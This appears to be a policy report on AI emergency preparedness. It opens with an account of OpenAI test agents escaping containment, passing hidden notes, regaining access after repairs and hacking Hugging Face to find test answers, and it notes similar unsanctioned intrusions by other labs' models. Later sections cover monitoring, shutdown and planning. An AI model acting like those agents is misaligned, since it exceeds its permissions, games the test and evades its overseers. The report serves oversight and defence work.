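In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents taking the test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Nobody had told them to look there. Players in earlier exercises had asked for early detection, prompt notice to government, attribution, independent analysis, agreed thresholds and better contact with AI developers. In the July incident, most of these were missing or came late. But the most serious gaps were inside a company, while the exercises had focused mainly on gaps in government.

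### Who noticed, and when

The timeline draws on OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026).

| Date | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training use an internal service to pass notes to one another and reach the internet | One OpenAI team notices |
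| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | An alert reaches on-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents' activity has caused | Responders find that the service is compromised and repair it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
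| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has informed law enforcement | It knows that AI agents did it, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, in case the attack has affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI doesn't know that its own agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents gain deeper access to OpenAI's own systems | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
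| 20 July | The companies compare evidence | They connect OpenAI's agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public learns who was responsible |

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had called the FBI before learning from OpenAI who was responsible. The FBI declined to comment. OpenAI said Reuters' story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. The accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. Reuters' sources put this on or around 20 July, while OpenAI mentions its enquiry as a customer three days earlier.

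A developer may not be the first to know when its AI escapes. In this case, the victim knew about the attack first, and the developer did not know it was involved until about a week after the intrusion ended.

### Warnings without a threshold

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. One team had seen agents passing notes and reaching the internet almost eight weeks before the company understood what had happened. On-call staff had also seen the notes in June. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' improvised message board or its significance. They treated the outage as a security fault, fixed it and let the tests resume.

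The European players spent much of their time arguing about whether they were in a crisis. OpenAI's staff faced a similar question with less time and stranger evidence, and they had no agreed rule about which behaviour required them to stop a test. Such a rule would have helped in June, when someone had to decide whether to continue, but it would have helped less in July unless it also required anyone who had seen the earlier signs to report them to the people in charge.

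OpenAI now plans to set such thresholds. Monitoring software will scan the agents' written reasoning, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This seems sensible, because a doubtful case would lead to a pause rather than more testing.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch agents that misbehaved in other ways.

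The discovery was also partly due to luck. The alert on 19 July was about the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate.

### Attribution and the tools to investigate

Once both companies were investigating, attribution took about a day. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server.

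Before that, Hugging Face had publicly raised two possibilities, both incorrect: that the attacker had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, or that it was using an unrestricted open-weight model. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agents were so sophisticated. He also said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

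RAND's players had considered China, terrorists and an AI agent as suspects. The real culprit was an AI agent that belonged to an American company, which didn't know the agent had escaped and was willing to help once it found out. Officials facing a similar attack could therefore start by asking the major developers to check their records, which would take little effort and might prevent a confrontation with the wrong country. This works only if the developer keeps good records and is honest about them, and it would not help against criminals running a downloaded model.

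Hugging Face also had a problem that does not appear in the published accounts of the exercises. It wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender examining an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

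In the European exercises an open-weight model made the crisis worse, but in the Hugging Face incident one helped the defenders. Players in Robot Insurgency had assumed that AI would be available for cyber defence if the country kept developing it. Hugging Face's experience suggests that defenders also need to arrange access beforehand. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models, according to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026).

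### Stopping the agents

OpenAI owned the computers and the models, so it didn't have to find machines belonging to thousands of other organisations, which RAND's players expected to be difficult. It still took OpenAI about five and a half hours from the alert on 19 July to begin stopping the tests, and in that time the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything using the main model and related models. On 29 July they found one more version and shut it down.

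A government trying to switch off unknown agents across a country would presumably need much longer. OpenAI's early repairs also support Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing an AI and removing the threat. Rebuilding the internal service erased the agents' message board, but they had created another by 8 July. On 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. A shutdown plan therefore has to include a search for whatever the agents left, even when the organisation owns every machine involved.

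### What the White House and Congress did

RAND's players advise a President in the middle of an attack, but in the July incident the important early decisions fell to on-call engineers. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, and the intrusion had ended eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part. By the time the federal government heard about the incident, a Principals Committee would have had little left to decide.

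The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI's timeline gives many events to the minute but lists no notice to the government. A law requiring prompt reports would not have solved this by itself if the deadline began only when a company knew about an attack, because OpenAI didn't know until 20 July. Requiring reports of near misses could have helped more, because OpenAI already knew on 5 July that its agents had taken control of an internal service.

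On 4 August, officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the details, but Semafor reports that it asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. This would give the government some of the contact with developers that players had wanted, but it would probably have missed the main model in the July incident, an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

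Lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In a September speech, President Trump defended his hands-off approach to regulation by citing competition with China. The speech was one of a series of similar statements by officials (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

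Congress responded mostly by investigating. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the agents had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect them in real time. Senator Josh Hawley later sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had already issued a subpoena.

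In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules once they took control of Congress in January, while Republicans asked whether existing laws were enough. One witness called for companies to report serious incidents to federal regulators (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

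### An independent analysis with limits

Players in several exercises wanted someone other than the developer to assess the AI. In this case METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

That period covers most of what the agents did to Hugging Face. It leaves out the signs in May, the June decision to let the test continue and the discovery on 19 and 20 July, which matter most for judging how the company responded. For those events, the public depends largely on OpenAI and reporters' anonymous sources.

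Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the agents' logs, and a later letter from his office called the company's reply "insufficient" because it had not released them. OpenAI might have had good reasons to withhold some of the material, since it could contain stolen data or methods that other attackers could copy. Giving government specialists confidential access would have addressed much of this concern. The independent testing that players requested would therefore achieve little unless the testers could also choose which records to examine.

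### Other incidents and longer delays

Hugging Face waited a week for an explanation, but some other organisations waited longer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, MeriTalk reports. A letter from Rep. Casar's office says the company had failed to detect these incidents for months.

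The UK AI Security Institute helped develop the European exercises. On 4 August, it disclosed that agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services during its own cybersecurity tests, according to another letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The agents did not need either action to complete their task.

In this case a government body was running the test. The exercises usually have officials respond to someone else's mistake, but an agency that tests dangerous models also needs a way to notice its own accidents and tell the people affected.

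The legal scholar Deven Desai lists further cases in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026). By early October, the number of companies Claude had hacked had risen to four, Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during cybersecurity experiments, and OpenAI's agents had also hacked government sites.

A late warning can lead to further harm even when the agent itself did little damage. Suppose an agent finds a hospital's passwords on a public website during a test and uses them, but the hospital doesn't hear about it for three months. Criminals could find the same passwords in the meantime. The hospital would need only a short message saying which passwords to replace. European players preferred similarly specific warnings to general alerts.

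A company can detect an incident without disclosing it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had targeted a wiki, but only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If the employees are right, better monitoring would not have made the incident public sooner, but the whistleblower protection that the Canadian workshop recommended might have.

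### How companies rehearse a catastrophe

AI executives have been preparing for much worse events. Curi reports that they expect a large attack, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin when agents escape from a company's tests or someone misuses a model that is already available. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

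The executives considered what the public and politicians would do next. They assumed that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI after the midterm elections but would run into difficulties. Many lawmakers would not understand the technology, slowing data centre construction could damage the economy, and people could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded. Their planning focused on educating members of Congress so that companies could influence the laws that followed a disaster.

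Axios bases this account mostly on unnamed sources. OpenAI said it holds preparedness exercises, but those could deal with purely technical emergencies, so its statement does not confirm the political planning. Axios gives no script, date or list of players for any session, so the rehearsals may have been anything from formal exercises to conversations among executives.

A government would rehearse the same attack mainly to restore power, protect people and find the cause. Companies may rehearse those tasks too, but the planning Axios describes is meant to protect their ability to operate and shape regulation. These purposes can conflict, because a company worried about a political backlash has a reason to delay bad news until it has a full explanation, while a hospital or water utility needs a warning immediately, even if it is incomplete. A joint exercise could test how a company handles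 this conflict by making it decide what to disclose before it knows whether its own agents were responsible.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

News reports often described OpenAI's agents as having gone rogue. In his Mapping Ignorance article, Desai objects that the phrase makes the agents sound beyond their developers' control, as if the companies could have done little about it. In his view, software with a fixed goal and no specified limits can be expected to pursue every available option, and computer scientists have recognised this problem for decades.

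Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit organisation, made a similar argument at the December hearing. He said the Hugging Face incident and others like it "trace back to human decisions", because people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the goals and supervised the runs. He said the law can require those people to take reasonable care.

OpenAI's findings strongly support this argument. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for using methods that OpenAI did not intend. People made all of these choices or could have noticed their effects, and staff had an opportunity to stop the test in June.

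Legal responsibility is still harder to establish than responsibility in the everyday sense. The main US anti-hacking statute requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases no person had asked the agent to break in. Hawley and Chilson both hold developers responsible, but Hawley has suggested changing the law to make them criminally liable, while Chilson prefers to use existing laws, including those against deceptive business practices.

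Organisations need containment plans whoever is to blame for an incident. When the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, its staff had to stop them without knowing who owned them, and a finding of negligence against OpenAI would not have helped. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, suggested that every organisation should be able to say whether it can spot an AI operating inside its network and whether it can shut that AI down fast.

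But the word can mislead planners. If they imagine an agent with no owner, they may start with weapons or a national shutdown when the quickest solution is to call the company running it. The October federal guidance uses "control incident", which is a better term for planning because it describes what the agent did without implying that nobody was responsible.

### Why small incidents don't settle the larger question

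The July attack was far less destructive than the one in Robot Insurgency. Nobody died, no power station failed, and Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. The developer, OpenAI, was identifiable and cooperative. It could also read its agents' reasoning, which showed that they were trying to pass a test, whereas RAND's players had to guess at the agents' motives.

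The harm was limited partly because Hugging Face responded well and partly because the agents had limited aims in the systems they entered. The agents had obtained credentials for the company's internal network, source code and messaging service. A criminal with the same access could have tried to sabotage the software that other organisations download from Hugging Face.

This is good evidence that AI agents can escape from a test, cooperate with one another and break into a real company before their developer notices. It is much weaker evidence that agents could take over factories worldwide, because someone who thinks such a catastrophe is unlikely might also have expected small escapes. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, and thinks small incidents are 90 per cent likely to come first if a catastrophe is on its way and 60 per cent likely to occur if it isn't. Seeing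 such incidents should raise their estimate of catastrophe only to about 14 per cent.

The absence of serious harm is not very reassuring either. If each escape had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that none of ten escapes became one. It would take about 60 harmless escapes to make a 5 per cent risk look implausible, even if the escapes were independent and equally dangerous.

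AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report that Desai cites. If few of those caused any damage, the typical incident today is probably close to harmless, though the total may include many trivial events and future agents will be more capable than the ones in these records. Planners could learn more from how far the agents got in each serious case and what stopped them. Hugging Face's own defences, for example, stopped the intrusion there about a week before the AI developer knew about it.

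## How could exercises become part of national emergency planning?

An exercise makes a country better prepared only if someone fixes the weaknesses it reveals. Emergency planners therefore treat exercises as part of a cycle. They write a plan, test it in an exercise, record the gaps, assign and fund fixes, and run another exercise to check that the fixes work. Most AI exercises since 2024 had no plan to test and ended once the organisers had recorded the gaps.

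### From after-action report to repair

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates US disaster response, sets out its version of the cycle in the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program. Organisers choose which capabilities to test, then design and run the exercise and compare what players did with what the plan required. They then write an after-action report and an improvement plan. The improvement plan lists each repair, its deadline and the organisation responsible, which still has to find the money.

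In Robot Insurgency, players couldn't tell which machines to switch off. RAND recorded the problem but has no authority to make anyone fix it. An improvement plan might give the Department of Transportation six months to list every company that can halt driverless vehicles, with a 24-hour phone number for each. In the next exercise, organisers could name one infected vehicle model and time how long officials took to reach the right engineer.

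The table shows how far the main exercises got, according to public accounts.

| Exercise | Plan written first | Gaps recorded | Repairs assigned | Exercised again after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's two AI exercises | Draft playbook, before the second | No public report | CISA finished the playbook | No public sign of it |
| US Army | None published | 19 points in a general's notes | Trials of new tools planned | Two exercises, but no account of repairs between them |
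| RAND, Robot Insurgency | No | Yes, in detail | No | No, only repeat runs of nearly the same script |
| RAND Europe | No | Yes | No | No |
| CSIS | No | Yes | Recommendations to Congress only | No |

CISA and the Army can order fixes but have published little about what went wrong in their exercises, while RAND and CSIS have published much more but can only recommend fixes. A government agency could combine these strengths by sponsoring a think tank's exercise and promising to respond to each finding in writing, naming an official responsible for every fix it accepts.

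FEMA's programme also includes drills, which test a single task, and full-scale exercises, in which people carry out the response. Nearly all the AI exercises have been discussions. In a simple drill, an official could telephone a cloud provider at two in the morning with a fictional order to suspend an account, and find out whether anyone on duty has the authority to obey it.

RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* explains why practice matters more for rare emergencies. The US has decades of experience responding to natural hazards, but major cyber incidents are less frequent, and without robust exercises it remains unclear whether the response to them would work. RAND recommends a series of exercises that focus on the main uncertainties and lead to further action. The case for exercises is at least as strong for AI emergencies, since officials have even less experience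 with them.

### Who would write the plans

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would handle three emergencies. In one, a company loses control of an AI system that is speeding up AI research. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model. In the third, people bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons.

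Preparedness can be divided into detecting a threat, warning senior officials, and responding. A warning can easily fail to reach those officials. A junior official might hear that a model has made AI research ten times faster but not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who doesn't see why faster research is a security threat.

To detect threats earlier, Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with AI company employees, a hotline whose staff understand AI, and auditors who work inside the companies like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor inside OpenAI might have learned in May 2026 that agents were passing notes to one another.

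They also propose an AI emergency preparedness office to forecast dangerous capabilities, write plans and alert the President. The plans would include triggers for action, simple flowcharts and contact details for officials, AI companies and firms that supply computing power. Regular drills would test the procedures and give staff realistic practice.

Chorev and Predd address national security leaders more generally. They argue that AI could force a change of strategy this decade, possibly during the current presidential term, and that leaders should work out the difficult trade-offs beforehand. They also want planners to look for ways to make the United States more competitive. They expect that some ideas that seem infeasible today will look obvious in hindsight, which is a good reason to write down options that nobody would approve now.

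Somani and colleagues, who focus on loss of control, found in 2025 that nobody had set clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's staff ran into this gap a year later. Somani and colleagues want AI developers to write procedures for passing warnings upwards and to practise them regularly. They also think governments should consider making incident reports mandatory and should protect employees who disclose risks.

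These proposals would need different kinds of authority:

| Proposal | Who would act | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, plans and drills (Wasil and colleagues) | Federal agencies | Mostly existing powers, plus money |
| Permanent preparedness office (Wasil and colleagues) | The President or Congress | A law, if the office is to outlast one administration |
| Auditors inside companies (Wasil and colleagues) | Federal agencies | The companies' consent, contract terms or a new law |
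| Contingency plans (Chorev and Predd) | National security leaders | Existing presidential powers |
| Company exercises and procedures (Somani and colleagues) | AI developers | None, unless a government makes them compulsory |

### Whether prevention deserves the money

Someone could accept all these gaps and still prefer to spend the money on preventing an emergency. Wasil and colleagues partly agree, and recommend focusing on prevention for open-weight models, for example by restricting the release of the most dangerous ones. A 2025 report listed by RAND examines when, in general, prevention, mitigation or response justifies its cost.

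This objection is much stronger against expensive preparations than against plans and drills, which are cheap. Suppose a drill programme costs $10 million a year and would reduce the damage from a $50 billion crisis by 2 per cent, or $1 billion. It would pay for itself if the chance of such a crisis were above 1 per cent a year. A programme of backup power systems costing $5 billion a year would have to reduce the damage far more to pay for itself.

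Exercises can also help prevent emergencies. A company can rehearse whether its engineers would stop a profitable test after an ambiguous warning. It might learn, before a real emergency, that no one on the night shift thinks they are allowed to stop one.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. This argument could appeal to officials who care little about loss of control, because a country that recovers quickly from AI failures can keep using AI.

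### Automatic cut-offs and authorised shutdowns

Gruetzemacher's proposal goes further than the others in matching responses to incidents. He separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately works against people, from accidental loss of control. An accident might happen because many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow, or because people depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer switch it off.

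For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors shut down by themselves when a measurement leaves the safe range. An AI circuit-breaker might disconnect a group of agents whose activity suddenly multiplied. If the circuit-breaker failed, it should leave the agents disconnected.

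He recommends deliberate escalation against an adversarial AI. Officials would authorise each step, with more drastic steps needing higher-level approval. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

He groups the measures into three classes:

| Class | Against an accident | Against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most about one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, defensive AI |
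| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Stopping OpenAI's agents in July did not require limits on public infrastructure, so that response would be Class 0 at most. The column is harder to determine, because the agents evaded restrictions but were trying to pass a test rather than to escape human control in general. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how responders would tell the difference, and he leaves detection and verification to later work.

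He suggests using a class of measures when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measures would cause. This is sensible if officials count the damage they expect, but dangerous if they count only the damage so far. Suppose a network shutdown costs $10 billion and an incident has already done $1 billion of damage, doubling every hour. If officials wait until the damage reaches $10 billion, about three hours and 20 minutes later, the country pays $20 billion in total, instead of the $11 billion it would pay if they acted immediately. But if the incident would have ended by itself at $2 billion, the early shutdown would be a very expensive mistake. Officials therefore need a quick way to estimate how an incident is growing, and an exercise could test their method.

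A President who can shut down networks to stop an AI could also use that power to silence opponents, and might exaggerate an AI threat to do so. This danger is serious, but it exists even without an AI plan. The Communications Act of 1934 already lets a President who proclaims a state or threat of war close communications facilities, and lawyers dispute how far this applies to the internet. Without a plan, a President might stretch this power during a crisis.

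A plan written before an emergency can include limits that Congress and the courts have time to examine. Each emergency order might name the systems it covers, expire after 48 hours unless Congress or a court extends it, and exempt the communications of journalists and opposition parties. Exercises should also test these limits by having one player request an order that the plan forbids and seeing whether anyone refuses.

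Officials would need drastic measures less often if AI systems had less access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on factors outside the model, such as where people use it and for what, because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. A power company can follow this approach now by letting an agent schedule repairs without connecting it to the switches that control the grid.

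### Planning for capabilities instead of forecasts

Exercises can also create false confidence. Officials who practise the same scenario every year become good at it and may mistake this for general readiness. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners preparing for one didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) uses this case to argue against planning for whichever disaster looks most likely, because even the most probable AI scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted. It proposes that governments instead collect a wide range of scenarios and look for capabilities that would help in many of them. Defence and homeland security planners have used this approach for years, but the paper says nobody has seriously applied it to AI.

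The planners cover four threats: loss of control, power concentration (in which AI helps a few people dominate everyone else), AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers.

| Threat | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
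| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is that actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does the AI take the decisive action without human approval? |
| Biological | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is that actor authorised to use AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI? |
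| Cyber | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Does the AI take the decisive action without human approval? |

If several scenarios fit the same combination, the planners keep a more severe one. This method makes neglected combinations easier to see. Viral Uplift begins with an accident, so it belongs to one of the four unintended biological combinations. Terrorists released the virus in both Munich exercises, so both belong to the intended and unauthorised combinations. None of these exercises covered a government deliberately using a biological capability that it was authorised to develop.

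Of the 15 national scenarios behind FEMA's 2007 list of target capabilities, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list. The axes make such bias visible, but they don't remove it, since another team might choose different ones.

Next, the planners list what a government might need to do. They define a capability as an action and something to apply it to, such as "contain" and "deployed AI system". They then rate every capability in every scenario:

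| Rating | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, applicability | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | 0 or 1 |
| *D*, deployability | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | 0 or 1 |
| *N*, necessity | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | 0 or 1 |
| *E*, effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
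| *X*, side effects | What harm would using it do? | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk) |

Each scenario also has a severity, *S*, of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence. If a capability doesn't apply, the raters leave its other ratings blank.

### The no-regret rule and a small example

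Mengesha and colleagues count a capability as no-regret in a scenario if it is applicable, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. A capability's no-regret score is the number of scenarios in which it passes all three tests:

no-regret score = number of scenarios where *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2

Suppose that a government compares two capabilities, naming a lead agency in advance and cutting off data centres, in four invented scenarios.

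| Scenario | Severity | Lead agency | Passes? | Data centre cut-off | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to a rented cloud server | 2 | *A*=1, *E*=2, *X*=1 | Yes | *A*=1, *E*=3, *X*=2 | Yes |
| Criminals use an open-weight model on their own machines | 1 | *A*=1, *E*=2, *X*=1 | Yes | *A*=1, *E*=1, *X*=3 | No |
| Someone releases a virus made with AI | 2 | *A*=1, *E*=2, *X*=1 | Yes | *A*=0 | No |
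| A hostile AI spreads to data centres worldwide | 3 | *A*=1, *E*=1, *X*=1 | No | *A*=1, *E*=3, *X*=3 | No |

The lead agency scores three out of four and the cut-off one out of four, so a government following the no-regret rule would name the agency first. A government mainly worried about the worst case might use another of the researchers' rules, which counts only scenarios where *S* = 3, *E* is at least 2 and the capability is necessary. If nothing could replace the cut-off in the last scenario, the cut-off would score one under that rule and the lead agency zero. The planners can change the rule without redoing the ratings.

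The no-regret score counts the scenarios in which a capability helps but doesn't subtract those in which it would do severe harm. A capability that passed in 20 scenarios and caused severe harm in eight would therefore rank above one that passed in 19 and caused severe harm in none. A government doesn't have to use a capability it has, but officials in a crisis may not know which scenario they are in. The score should therefore appear next to a count of the scenarios with *X* = 3.

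Deployability (*D*) isn't part of the formula, but it helps a government decide when to start building a no-regret capability. A government that could improvise the capability during a crisis can spend its money elsewhere first, but if *D* = 0, it has to start before the crisis.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed, with at most two ratings for each. They assigned the ratings themselves, without a panel of outside experts. Eight scenarios for each of four threats would make 32, but they report a library of 28 in one place and 29 in another. They treat the resulting ranking as tentative and present it as an illustration of the method.

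Coordination helped in many crises but rarely decided the outcome. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules tested. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis (*E* = 3). Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system passed in 32 per cent, the highest share.

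The researchers suggest that if rankings stay this stable, a government could act before its members agree on how much risk to accept. This is plausible for coordination, which costs little. But all the rules they compared use the same ratings and require an effectiveness of at least 2, so the rules agree partly because of how they were built.

The raters judged that a government would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62 per cent) and power concentration (57 per cent). It was smaller for biological threats (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions could handle more of the response.

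Raters judged that some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities. If each of the 12 worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work only about 28 per cent of the time. This would be a strong argument for plans that need fewer capabilities, but it assumes the raters were right that no substitutes existed, and people in real emergencies sometimes find one.

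Such ratings are informed guesses where no government has tried the task, but exercises could improve them. Suppose raters think officials could get a cloud account suspended within an hour. If it takes nine hours in a drill, planners should change *D* from 1 to 0 and add the task to the list of repairs.

Exercises can also measure how likely a response is to perform as well as its planners intend, which Jackson calls response reliability in *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*. If officials suspended the account on time in nine out of ten drills with working telephones but only three out of ten without them, reporting just the first result would create the false confidence that critics fear. Organisers can best guard against this by varying the scenario and disabling something the plan relies on.

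### What the United States has adopted

The main US directives on AI in 2026 dealt largely with security and adoption. The White House issued *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on AI innovation and security, on 2 June. It gave officials 30 days to prioritise the cybersecurity of national security systems and the Pentagon's networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later, the President issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. Accountability would help in an emergency, but a plan also has to specify who may switch a system off.

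Congress went a little further towards planning in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense. Its tasks include assessing where AI is heading and analysing its risks, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the committee's procedural duties are minimal. It must "meet at least once every three months" and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, so it might meet only three or four times before then. The provision gives it no dedicated staff or budget, so someone else will have to pay to fix any gaps it identifies.

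A House Armed Services Committee text for the next defence act includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) mentions contingency and emergency response plans, but as part of a study of whether the Pentagon should run its own secure project to develop AGI. Those plans would concern the project rather than a national AI emergency.

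None of these measures appears to require the government to rehearse an AI crisis. The closest requirement is more general. Congress passed it after Hurricane Katrina, and it has FEMA hold national exercises at least every two years. One of these could cover an AI emergency, so the government could start regular AI exercises without a new law, though a law would make it harder for a later administration to stop them.

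### Secrecy and the companies' influence

In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Secrecy makes it hard to learn from an exercise, because hospitals can't fix weaknesses they don't know about and Congress can't question agencies about missed deadlines it hasn't been told of. But a full report on a failed shutdown drill could help an attacker. The government could publish how many repairs were overdue and which agencies were responsible, and give the technical details only to the organisations that need them and to congressional committees with security clearance. Mengesha and colleagues add that allies can easily exchange a scenario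 library because it describes threats without revealing intelligence.

Companies may also shape the plans to suit themselves. According to Tucker, technology companies were pitching ideas in August that would allow their federal contracts to continue. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms of a September agreement between the President and industry leaders as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company writing its own emergency plan has an incentive to set a high threshold for shutting down its product.

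Leaving companies out would be worse, because they know how their systems work and usually control the means of stopping them. Officials can ask companies for facts and still decide on thresholds themselves. They can also test what companies tell them. If a developer says it can stop every copy of a model within ten minutes, a government observer can ask it to do so in a drill and time the shutdown.

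### Britain's capability assessment and the incident rules

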